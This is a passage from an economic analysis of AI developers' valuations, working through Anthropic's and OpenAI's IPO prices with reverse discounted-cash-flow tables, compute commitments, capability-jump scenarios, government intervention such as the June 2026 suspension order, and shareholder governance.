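Running the same calculation at Anthropic's offering price, with starting revenue of $68 billion, gives required revenue of about $2.29 trillion in year ten. This is the path at a 15% discount rate and a 25% mature margin, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Margin | Free cash flow | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −6.5% | −6 | −5 |
| 3 | 195 | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
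| 5 | 395 | 7.5% | 30 | 15 |
| 8 | 1,133 | 18% | 204 | 67 |
| 10 | 2,290 | 25% | 572 | 141 |
| 11 onwards | grows 2% a year | 25% | 584 in year 11 | 1,110 |

To justify its price, Anthropic would need revenue to grow by 42% a year, from $68 billion to about $2.29 trillion in year ten. The first five years together contribute about $13 billion of present value, less than 1% of the price. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin at maturity, the revenue needed in year ten falls to about $601 billion, which requires growth of 24% a year. Starting from the October run rate of $81 billion instead of $68 billion lowers the $2.29 trillion requirement by less than 1%.

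A temporary lead adds little to a valuation this large. If a jump brought Anthropic an extra $20 billion of free cash flow in each of the first two years and nothing afterwards, it would be worth about $33 billion, or 2% of the price. If the jump instead raised revenue by 10% from year ten onward, with no change in margins, it would be worth about $125 billion.

The $1.5 trillion includes cash that investors have just paid in. Oreskovic's figures imply up to $118 billion of new cash, with $26 billion from the seven partners and as much as $92 billion from the public if the banks running the sale use their option to sell extra shares. Subtracting the full $118 billion leaves about $1.38 trillion as the value of the business itself.

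| Value that the business has to justify | Revenue needed (15%, 25%) | Revenue needed (10%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion, ignoring cash | $2.29 trillion | $0.60 trillion |
| $1.38 trillion, after subtracting new cash | $2.10 trillion | $0.55 trillion |

Anthropic will soon spend much of this cash, but the negative margins in the early years already include that spending, so the calculation should also include the money raised to fund it. A complete calculation would also subtract the cash that Anthropic had before the offering and add its debts.

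The choice of share count affects the required revenue more than the cash does. At the first day's closing price, the two share counts give values of $1.27 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Under the stricter settings, the lower value requires about $1.9 trillion of revenue in year ten and the higher value requires about $2.7 trillion.

### How much of all AI spending that would take

Peterson compared the required revenue with three hypothetical totals for worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036. Other companies, such as those that build products on AI models, would keep some of that money. The capture share is the fraction of the total that reaches a given developer or group of developers. If half of all spending reached model developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic took 60% of that, their joint capture share would be 30%.

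The table gives the joint share the two companies would need, first at the prices in the original calculation and then at the November prices of $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion. At the November prices, they need about $4.2 trillion or $1.1 trillion in year ten.

| Spending in 2036 | Spring prices (15%, 25%) | Spring prices (10%, 40%) | November prices (15%, 25%) | November prices (10%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
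| $2 trillion | 140% | 37% | 209% | 55% |
| $5 trillion | 56% | 15% | 84% | 22% |
| $10 trillion | 28% | 7% | 42% | 11% |

A share above 100% is impossible, and even 84% would leave only 16% for Google, every other model developer and all the software and service companies that use their models. For comparison, the research firm Gartner forecast just over $1 trillion of spending on AI software and services in 2026. That figure may include sales between businesses, so final spending today is probably smaller.

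Ordinary subscriptions can supply only a small part of this revenue. In February 2026, according to figures Peterson cites, OpenAI had over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million users on paid business plans. If it reached 200 million subscriptions and 100 million business seats, they would bring in $52.8 billion a year at roughly current prices. To justify its March valuation, OpenAI would still need another $295 billion from usage fees under the easier assumptions and $1.27 trillion under the stricter ones, unless it found income beyond selling access to its models.

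### Pricing Anthropic on its 2028 revenue

Many investors use a shorter method. Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* reports that in August, bankers and investors were valuing Anthropic at a multiple of its projected 2028 revenue. At the forecast's midpoint of $195 billion, the offering price was 7.7 times 2028 revenue.

Investors compared Anthropic with the software company Palantir, which was trading at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and with SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare, both at 41.6 times. Such comparisons show only whether one expensive company is cheaper than another. Applying the 41.6 multiple to Anthropic's 2028 revenue without adjustment would give a value of $8.1 trillion, but this would be misleading because the multiple is based on expected 2026 revenue at companies with different costs and growth.

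Applying a multiple to future revenue gives a future value, which the appraiser should then discount to the present. If Anthropic is worth ten times its revenue at the end of 2028, it will be worth $1.95 trillion then. Discounting that by 15% a year for two years gives $1.47 trillion, close to the offering price. The choice of ten as the multiple still depends on unstated assumptions about margins and later growth.

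Revenue multiples are particularly misleading after a capability jump. Suppose a brief lead adds $20 billion to Anthropic's 2028 revenue, and the new customers leave in 2029. An investor who values the company at 7.7 times revenue would add $154 billion to its value. But if serving costs stay at the first-half level of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the extra sales would leave shareholders only $17 billion, before taxes and cloud platform fees.

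Reaching $195 billion in 2028 would take growth of about 75% a year from the third-quarter pace, well above the 42% in the reverse valuation. If Anthropic managed it, revenue would then have to grow by about 35% a year for eight more years to reach $2.29 trillion, but by only about 15% a year to reach $601 billion. The forecast therefore supports the $601 billion case much more than the $2.29 trillion one. It also came from a company preparing to sell shares, before quarterly growth slowed.

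### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to buy a large part of the computing it would need for this growth. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the commitments in the prospectus of 2 November. About $69.8 billion was due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. About $447.5 billion was due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

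Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Contracts worth $213.8 billion either depend on conditions, such as suppliers raising the money to build, or already let one side terminate. With some exceptions, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

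Most of the $895 billion pays for computing that Anthropic will use to earn future revenue. A forecast of free cash flow already deducts that cost, so subtracting the $895 billion from Anthropic's value as if it were debt would count the cost twice. The appraiser should instead check that the forecast margins allow for the payments.

The easier version of the reverse valuation barely passes this check. Anthropic's computing commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue grows by 24% a year, it averages about $133 billion in years two to four. Computing would take 87% of that, leaving only 13% for staff, taxes, cloud platforms' fees and the margin of 0% to 10% assumed in the model. At 42% growth, revenue averages about $203 billion and computing takes 57%. Anthropic could cancel some contracts or sell spare capacity, but its contracts suggest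 it is planning for much faster growth over the next few years than the easier case needs.

Fixed commitments also make a shortfall in demand more expensive. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion of revenue, owes $60 billion for computing and has other costs equal to 15% of revenue:

| Revenue | Profit if the computing bill is fixed | Profit if the bill moves with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | $50.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
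| $100 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| $70 billion | −$0.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| $50 billion | −$17.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

A 30% revenue shortfall eliminates the entire profit if the bill is fixed, but less than a third of it if the bill can shrink. The gain from strong demand may not make up for this, because the developer can serve extra customers only if it has enough chips. If capacity limits revenue to $110 billion, equal chances of strong demand and a 30% shortfall give an average profit of $16.5 billion instead of $25 billion.

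A rival that loses customers when another developer's AI capability jumps may therefore lose a larger percentage of its value than of its revenue. Anthropic has already faced a smaller version of this pressure, going from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of short-term computing costs and accounting expenses that didn't immediately use cash.

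### Does the price need a capability jump?

At its offering price, Anthropic's valuation doesn't look extraordinary beside those of the largest technology companies. On the day Anthropic began trading, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News. An investor might think that Anthropic only has to become another company of this kind. That might happen without transformative AI or even much further progress, because today's models could already change much of the software industry and customers are still learning to use them.

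Anthropic's shareholders have to wait for most of their profits, so the company has to become worth much more than $1.5 trillion to reward them. In the 15% case, it would be worth about $4.5 trillion at the end of year ten, after producing $1.3 trillion of free cash flow. In the 10% case, it would be worth about $3.1 trillion. Inflation will have made those dollars less valuable, but either outcome would put Anthropic among today's most valuable companies.

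The required revenue is harder to reach than the required market value. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in a record quarter in 2026, a pace of $326 billion a year. Anthropic would need nearly twice that annual revenue in the easier case and seven times that in the harder one. The 40% margin in the easier case is also high. ServiceNow, a software company that doesn't have to train leading AI models, kept 34.5% of its revenue as free cash flow in 2025, or 19.7% after subtracting the cost of paying staff in shares.

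Electricity use is another way to judge the harder case. OpenAI earned about $20 billion a year from 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, or roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $2.29 trillion of revenue would require about 218 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency projection that Wang and Chen cite implies that all the world's data centres will draw an average of about 108 gigawatts in 2030. Anthropic would therefore have to earn several times as much per gigawatt as OpenAI did. Cheaper computing alone wouldn't guarantee this, because competition could force developers to pass the savings on to customers. AI would probably have to do much more valuable work.

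Developers would also probably lose some of their present value if progress stopped. Rivals and open-weight developers would catch up with a model that no longer improved, and small software companies could build products on it as good as the developers' own. Most of the gains might then go to customers and to companies that sell finished products, even though businesses would go on adopting the models for years and developers might know best how to get useful work out of their own. A developer's valuation can therefore depend on continued progress without depending on a sudden jump.

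Whether today's valuations require something close to transformative AI depends more on the discount rate and margin than on one's view of AI. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, success as a very large technology company is enough. With a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin, the required $2.29 trillion in revenue seems hard to reach unless AI does a large share of the work that people now do, which would be close to transformative AI. Neither case requires a sudden jump in capability.

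Investors with different expectations can also arrive at the same valuation. Suppose one investor thinks Anthropic would be worth $600 billion without transformative AI and $5.1 trillion with it, and gives transformative AI a 20% chance. The weighted average is $1.5 trillion. Another investor who gives transformative AI no chance, but expects steady growth worth $1.5 trillion, would pay the same price. We therefore can't infer from the price alone which view buyers hold. Nolan reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus warned investors of a possible jump, stating that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of pace driven by AI doing research.

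Today's valuations may be too high. Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price that plausible future cash flows can't justify, and they count highly valued private model developers among the parts of the AI industry with bubble-like features. Cameron quotes Oxford business professor Gerry Tsoukalas as saying that Anthropic's valuation assumes it "wins at absolutely everything". That is a fair description of the harder case but overstates the easier one, in which two companies with 22% of a $5 trillion market could justify both of their prices.

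Investors' expectations also changed quickly. Reuters reported that some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's offering value from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within weeks, and that OpenAI had sought $1.5 trillion before accepting $1.25 trillion. At the stricter settings, a $2 trillion price would have required Anthropic to earn about $3.1 trillion of revenue in year ten, some $800 billion more than required by the price investors eventually paid. An appraiser who treated the market price as a precise forecast of future revenue would have had to cut that forecast by a quarter in about a month.

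## Who collects the gains when one developer pulls far ahead

A capability jump can create trillions of dollars of value and still raise the leading developer's share price only slightly. Customers, suppliers, business partners and governments may all take part of the gain before shareholders get anything. How much they take depends largely on how long the developer stays ahead and what it does with its best model.

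### Four outcomes in numbers

An appraiser can estimate what reaches shareholders each year by multiplying four numbers:

cash for shareholders = total spending × capture share × free cash flow margin × fraction that shareholders keep.

Peterson calculates a joint capture share for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the same method works for a single developer. In the invented examples below, developers always receive half of customers' spending on AI. Without a jump, developer A collects 30% of that half, so its capture share is 15%.

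Where a cell has two figures, the first applies to each of years one to three and the second to year four. After that, cash flow grows by 2% a year.

| Outcome | A's lead | Total spending per year | A's capture share | Free cash flow margin | Fraction shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | none | $1.5 trillion, then $5 trillion | 15% | 10%, then 25% | 100% |
| Rivals catch up quickly | 6 months | $1.5 trillion, then $5 trillion | 20%, then 15% | 15%, then 25% | 100% |
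| Near-monopoly | 3 years | $2 trillion, then $5 trillion | 45%, then 20% | 35%, then 25% | 100% |
| A keeps its best model and enters other industries | over 5 years | $1.5 trillion, then $10 trillion | 10%, then 15% | −40%, then 20% | 100%, then 90% |
| The state intervenes | 3 years | $2 trillion, then $5 trillion | 20%, then 15% | 20% | 75% |

With a 15% discount rate, A's shares are worth:

| Outcome | Cash for shareholders, years 1–3 | Cash for shareholders, year 4 | Value of A's shares | Change from no jump |
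|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | $22.5 billion a year | $187.5 billion | $1.00 trillion | – |
| Rivals catch up quickly | $45 billion a year | $187.5 billion | $1.05 trillion | +5% |
| Near-monopoly | $315 billion a year | $250 billion | $1.98 trillion | +98% |
| A enters other industries | −$60 billion a year | $270 billion | $1.23 trillion | +23% |
| The state intervenes | $60 billion a year | $112.5 billion | $0.71 trillion | −29% |

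If rivals catch up in six months, developer A collects 90% of developers' revenue for half a year and then goes back to 30%. Its revenue is a third higher over the first three years, but its shares gain only 5%. Customers get most of the benefit, because they soon have several developers competing to sell them the better model.

In the near-monopoly, A keeps 90% of developers' revenue for three years and 40% afterwards, since some customers stay when rivals catch up. About two thirds of the increase in A's value comes from the three years of dominance, and the rest from the customers who stay.

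A might not have enough chips to earn $900 billion a year. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, that would take about 86 gigawatts, or four fifths of what all the world's data centres may draw in 2030, so A would have to charge far more for the same computing. If a capacity shortage halved A's revenue during the lead and its margin stayed the same, its shares would be worth $1.62 trillion. Some customers would also resist depending on one supplier. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant developer was the bigger worry, partly because government buyers have to compare suppliers.

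If A reserves its best model for its own businesses, it loses some AI sales and spends heavily for three years on laboratories, staff and acquisitions. From year four it earns $500 billion from selling AI and $1 trillion in other industries, where customers spend $5 trillion. Partners who own part of the new businesses take a tenth of the cash. The result depends mostly on how much A can sell in those industries. If it sold twice as much there and partners still took a tenth, its shares would be worth about $2.14 trillion, 8% more than in the near-monopoly scenario.

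When the state intervenes, A has the same technical lead as in the near-monopoly, but the government limits who can buy its model, later holds down its prices, and takes a quarter of its free cash flow in a special tax. A's shareholders end up worse off than if there had been no jump. The limits on sales and prices hurt them more than the tax does. A's shares would be worth $1.49 trillion with the tax alone and $0.94 trillion with the limits alone.

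These outcomes don't have equal chances, so an appraiser shouldn't simply average them. The next section adds probabilities.

### Why innovators keep so little

Innovators have historically received only a small part of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated the profits that American companies earned by keeping some of the returns from their innovations, and concluded that they were a minuscule fraction of the benefit to society. In a paper the year before, he had put the fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001.

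Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gains from an innovation, and that their profits then shrank by about 20% a year as others copied or replaced it. If the benefit to society stays constant forever and the discount rate is 9%, these two estimates explain why innovators' overall share is only 2.2%.

An AI developer far ahead of its rivals could do much better than this average. If the developer started with 30% of the gains, it would keep 9% of the gains' present value if its share shrank by 20% a year, and 19% if its share shrank by only 5% a year. The length of the lead therefore matters about as much as what the developer can charge at the beginning.

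Nordhaus's 2.2% is a share of all the benefits to society, which are much larger than customer spending, so using it as the capture share in the first table would make A look almost worthless. It is more useful as a check. If it applied to A, the $250 billion that shareholders receive in year four of the near-monopoly would correspond to social benefits of about $11 trillion a year, close to a tenth of today's world output.

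### Who controls the other things customers need

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece examined why imitators and suppliers often earn more from an invention than its inventor does. One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and began selling in the United States in 1973. But hospitals also needed training and maintenance, which established medical companies could better provide. Within about eight years, EMI had left the business and General Electric had become the market leader.

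In Teece's explanation, who profits from an invention depends on who owns the complementary assets. If an asset is generic, such as ordinary office space, many companies can supply it and none can demand much of the profit. The owner of a specialised asset has much more bargaining power, especially when others can easily copy the invention.

Bringing an AI-designed drug to market still requires laboratories, clinical trials, regulatory approval and a sales force. While only one developer's model can design such drugs, several drug companies may compete for access to it, and the developer can demand a large part of the profit. Once a second developer catches up, the drug companies can make the two developers compete instead. How much the first developer receives may therefore depend on whether it negotiates before or after the second catches up.

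Companies with specialised products can also build their own AI. Peterson describes how the robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models because OpenAI had a broad range of goals and Figure needed models designed for its robots. A large lead in general capability would make leaving more expensive, but companies like Figure would still need specialised models.

### How AI pricing can limit its own market

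*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign developer. The developer can charge each company a fixed access fee and a fee that rises with the amount of AI it uses. Each company either adopts AI or keeps its old production method. The developer usually does best by charging as much as it can without making companies refuse to adopt.

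Suppose a company spends $100 on labour to produce a service without AI. With AI, it still needs $30 of skilled labour. If there is no access fee, the developer can charge up to $70 for using the AI.

Once many companies adopt AI, however, the workers they replace compete for other jobs and wages fall. The old method might then cost only $85, so the developer could charge no more than $55. Forecasts that multiply the number of jobs AI could do by today's wages may therefore be too high.

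An access fee lowers the highest possible usage fee further. In the model,

highest usage fee = cost without AI × (*F* ÷ (*F* + *φ*))^(1 ÷ (*σ* − 1)) − cost of remaining labour,

where *F* is the company's other fixed costs, *φ* is the access fee and *σ* measures how easily customers switch between companies' products. If the access fee is half of the other fixed costs and *σ* is 5, the highest usage fee falls from $55 to about $47.

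The same calculation shows why a government can't protect customers by capping only one fee. If it capped the usage fee at $47, the developer could add an access fee equal to half of each company's other fixed costs and still keep its customers. A cap on one fee may therefore cost shareholders much less than it appears to.

Athey and Scott Morton also find that a developer's high fees shrink its own market. Usage fees raise the prices of products made with AI, and access fees reduce the number of companies that can afford to make them. If the fees go to a foreign developer, the country paying them has less income to spend on those products. Both skilled and unskilled workers can end up worse off, which gives governments outside A's home country a particular reason to regulate or tax A.

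The model assumes that there is only one AI seller and that companies adopt AI completely or not at all. It fits a near-monopoly better than today's market, and it describes what could happen without estimating how large the effects would be.

### Suppliers and distributors

The leading developer needs chips, data centres and ways to reach customers. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a single bottleneck in this supply chain can raise the final price, citing Nvidia's position in advanced chips as an example. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs.

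Chip makers may collect more when several developers share a jump in capability than when only one has made it. Suppose developer A can earn $100 from using a chip and developer B can earn only $25. A can outbid B by paying slightly more than $25, though a powerful chip maker could refuse to sell at that price and demand more. If B catches up and can also earn $100, the two will bid the price towards $100 for as long as chips are scarce.

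Existing contracts also protect A for a while. A cloud company that promised capacity at a fixed price can't raise that price just because A's model has improved. But A needs more capacity to serve its new customers, and it has to buy that capacity after everyone knows what the jump is worth.

Distributors take a smaller share. According to Peterson, cloud marketplaces kept about 16% of the sales they handled for Anthropic in 2025, or about 7.6% of its total revenue. At the same rate, A would pay distributors $68 billion a year in the near-monopoly. A might be able to negotiate a lower rate, because a cloud platform without the best model would lose customers. It would have less bargaining power over companies that control phone operating systems or office software, since customers can't easily replace those. The free cash flow margins in the first table already include these payments, so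 subtracting them again would count them twice.

### Income beyond selling access

The leading developer's income from selling access to its model falls soon after rivals catch up. A royalty or ownership stake that it obtained during its lead can keep paying for years, and such lasting income usually adds much more to a valuation than a brief rise in sales.

Suppose a drug company offers A a choice between $2 million in usage fees and 5% of the sales of any resulting drug. The drug has a 10% chance of reaching the market. If it does, it will bring in $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in year ten. At a 15% discount rate, the royalty is worth about $7 million today. If A's model also helped the drug reach the market in year five, the royalty would be worth about $14 million.

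Developers are clearly interested in such arrangements, but there is little evidence that they bring in money. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing, intellectual-property agreements and results-based fees for scientific work. In one collaboration that Peterson examined, GPT-5 designed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran in an automated laboratory. The partners reported cutting the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share of the sales.

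AI developers have also taken ownership stakes in other businesses. In December 2025, OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, whose businesses provide accounting and IT services. In May 2026, it announced majority ownership of the OpenAI Deployment Company, which helps customers install AI and redesign their work around it. Outside investors reportedly get a minimum return of 17.5% and their profits are capped, so OpenAI's stake could do poorly if the business is only moderately successful. Anthropic bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio and reportedly committed about $300 million for a minority stake in a new services company.

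When a developer owns part of another company, an appraiser should count only that part. If the developer owns 20% of a company with $10 billion of revenue and $1 billion of profit, its share of the profit is $200 million. Adding the full $10 billion to the developer's revenue and applying the developer's own profit margin would greatly overvalue the stake.

Services businesses also tend to have lower margins than software. The consulting company Accenture had $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, or 15.6% of revenue. In the stricter version of Peterson's reverse valuation, a services business of that size would supply only about 3% of the free cash flow that OpenAI and Anthropic would each need in year ten.

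A can sell advertising without entering another industry. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks, though that is still tiny compared with the company's other sales.

A developer can also restrict who uses its strongest model. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected users and then released Fable, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safety restrictions. The company could therefore sell much of the new capability to ordinary customers while restricting the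 most dangerous uses.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, but this is weak evidence that a developer would use its best model to take over other industries. Anthropic did so because of the risk of misuse, and its acquisitions outside AI have been small. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind created as a separate company, comes closer because it uses AI to develop its own drugs. But it still has to pay for testing and wait for regulatory approval like any other drug developer.

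### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has shown that it can cut off a developer's best models within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

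The government didn't explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it covers the mere use of AI models.

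The US government first let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Its intervention also affected OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request the same month.

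An 18-day shutdown takes up about a tenth of a six-month lead but less than 2% of a three-year one. The longer-term loss may be larger. Some European lawmakers called the American government's power a "kill switch", and foreign customers who agree may keep a second supplier even if its model is worse. Bove noted that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with Anthropic's share offering. The offering went ahead in November at a $1.5 trillion valuation, though investors might have paid more without that risk.

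### Other ways the state could take a share

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government broader powers to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to others.

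An approval requirement might not shorten A's lead. If A and B each have to wait three months, the gap between their releases stays the same. B also can't distil A's model until A releases it. A would receive its money three months later, which costs little at a 15% discount rate. The requirement would hurt A much more if a foreign rival could sell without waiting.

American antitrust law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product and generally lets it charge high prices. But it prohibits a company from gaining or protecting a monopoly by using anticompetitive tactics to exclude rivals. A would face more legal risk if it bought B or signed contracts that stopped cloud companies from selling B's model. European law can also treat a dominant company's unfair prices as an abuse.

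The state could also tax unusually large profits. Britain did this with oil and gas producers in 2022, after energy prices rose sharply. A forecast has to account for this tax separately from ordinary corporate taxes, which are already deducted in the free cash flow margin.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would use a contract instead of a tax. A developer would promise in advance to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of world output. Developers are easier to persuade while nobody knows who will win, because each thinks it will probably never have to pay.

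Suppose A promised to donate 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. If A's profit equaled its free cash flow in the near-monopoly, $315 billion a year, it would donate about $2 billion. With $3 trillion of profit, it would donate $371 billion, or about 12%. A clause like this barely affects a developer the size of today's largest companies, but it matters in valuations that depend on one developer becoming much larger than that.

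The most extreme step would be for the state to take control of A. Congress did something similar with nuclear technology in 1946, when it gave a government commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the facilities that produced it. Sobhan reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models with nuclear weapons in 2026. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, but the amount would depend heavily on the valuation date. In the example above, shareholders would receive $1.00 trillion at the price before the jump and $1.98 trillion at the price after it.

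### What shareholders can claim

Anthropic's public shareholders have a claim on its profits but almost no control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

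Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

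Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's share has any right to Anthropic's profits, so an appraiser shouldn't subtract 50.1% of the company's value because the founders have 50.1% of the votes. The founders also own ordinary shares and have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but that doesn't change what other shareholders receive. The risk is that the people in control may choose to earn less, or to keep the money in the company longer than shareholders would like.

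As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have some legal freedom in how they do this. Delaware law lets larger shareholders sue over the balance, but it generally protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest.

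A public benefit company might charge less than it could. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that a developer that values public welfare as well as profit should price closer to its costs, but that one that cares mainly about protecting jobs should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, to slow adoption. Either choice reduces profit. If A's board lowered prices enough to cut its margin from 35% to 20% during the near-monopoly, and revenue stayed the same, its shares would lose about $308 billion, or 16% of their value.

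It is unclear how much investors should deduct for this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. But Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are better able to insist on keeping control. Few of the companies in Ritter's data also had anything like Anthropic's trust.

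OpenAI has limited investors' gains more directly. Its earlier structure capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a right to significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That right would dilute other shareholders only if OpenAI does extremely well, so an appraiser who ignores it would overstate their gains from a very large jump in AI capability.

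### Whether a fast jump could outrun the state

Many people expect governments to intervene long before one developer controls a large part of the economy. The June order supports that expectation, because the government suspended Anthropic's best models over a safeguard problem the company considered minor, even though Anthropic had nothing close to a monopoly. Officials would have stronger reasons to intervene if a developer had a much larger lead, and rivals and displaced workers would probably press them to.

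The usual reply is that a sudden jump could be over before governments understood what had happened, particularly if A used its model internally for months or recursive self-improvement sped up its progress. The reply is much stronger for some kinds of intervention than for others:

| Action | How long it took or would take |
|---|---|
| Suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours |
| Britain's 2022 tax on oil and gas profits | In force from the day of the announcement, and passed by Parliament seven weeks later |
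| Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act | 18 months to begin |
| American antitrust case over Google's search monopoly | Almost five years from the lawsuit to the decision on remedies |

Antitrust action would come too late to affect a six-month lead, and probably a three-year one, but the government can stop sales almost immediately. The leading developer needs customers to make money, so it can't earn a near-monopoly's revenue while hiding from the government.

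Governments may choose not to stop a domestic leader. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that whoever keeps going while others pause "could inherit the lead", and officials who worry about China may prefer to help the leader and use its models themselves. Athey and Scott Morton add that concentrated ownership could give a developer's owners more political power and make them harder to tax. Government intervention could then protect the leader's profits instead of reducing them.

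If A became powerful enough to ignore the state, its shareholders might not benefit. They depend on courts to enforce their claim on A's profits, and a company that no government could control would have little reason to pay them. An appraiser who assumes that A is powerful enough to escape taxes and regulation can't also assume that its shareholders receive everything it earns.

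## Valuing a developer when a jump may or may not come

Someone who buys shares in developer A today doesn't know whether any developer will make a large capability jump, or whether A will be the one to make it. An appraiser can value A separately in each case and weight the results by their probabilities. Many published valuations instead use a single growth path, which can produce a price that fits none of the possible outcomes.

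### What a single growth path leaves out

Damodaran valued Anthropic using the pathway he considered most likely, and the bankers in Wang's report used a single forecast of 2028 revenue. The most likely outcome can be far from the average, as with a lottery ticket that will most likely win nothing but is still worth something before the draw.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated what a buyer would earn over ten years by paying $2 trillion for Anthropic, if revenue after next year grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace. With revenue of $82 billion next year, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. With $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. A forecast of $137 billion, halfway between the two, might have little chance of being right.

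### A probability tree

A probability tree lists the possible outcomes and multiplies the chances along each branch. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a large jump, and a 30% chance that A wins if one comes. All the values are in today's money:

| Outcome | Probability | Value of A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 75% | $600 billion | $450 billion |
| A jump, and A wins | 25% × 30% = 7.5% | $12 trillion | $900 billion |
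| A jump, and A loses | 25% × 70% = 17.5% | $100 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Total | 100% | | $1.37 trillion |

As a formula,

value = (1 − *q*) × *N* + *q* × (*w* × *W* + (1 − *w*) × *L*),

where *q* is the chance of a jump, *w* is A's chance of winning if it comes, and *N*, *W* and *L* are A's values with no jump, as the winner and as a loser.

About two thirds of A's value comes from an outcome with a 7.5% probability. An investor who pays the fair price of $1.37 trillion therefore has a 92.5% chance of ending up with shares worth less than half that. If the shares later lose half their value, that alone doesn't prove the buyer overpaid.

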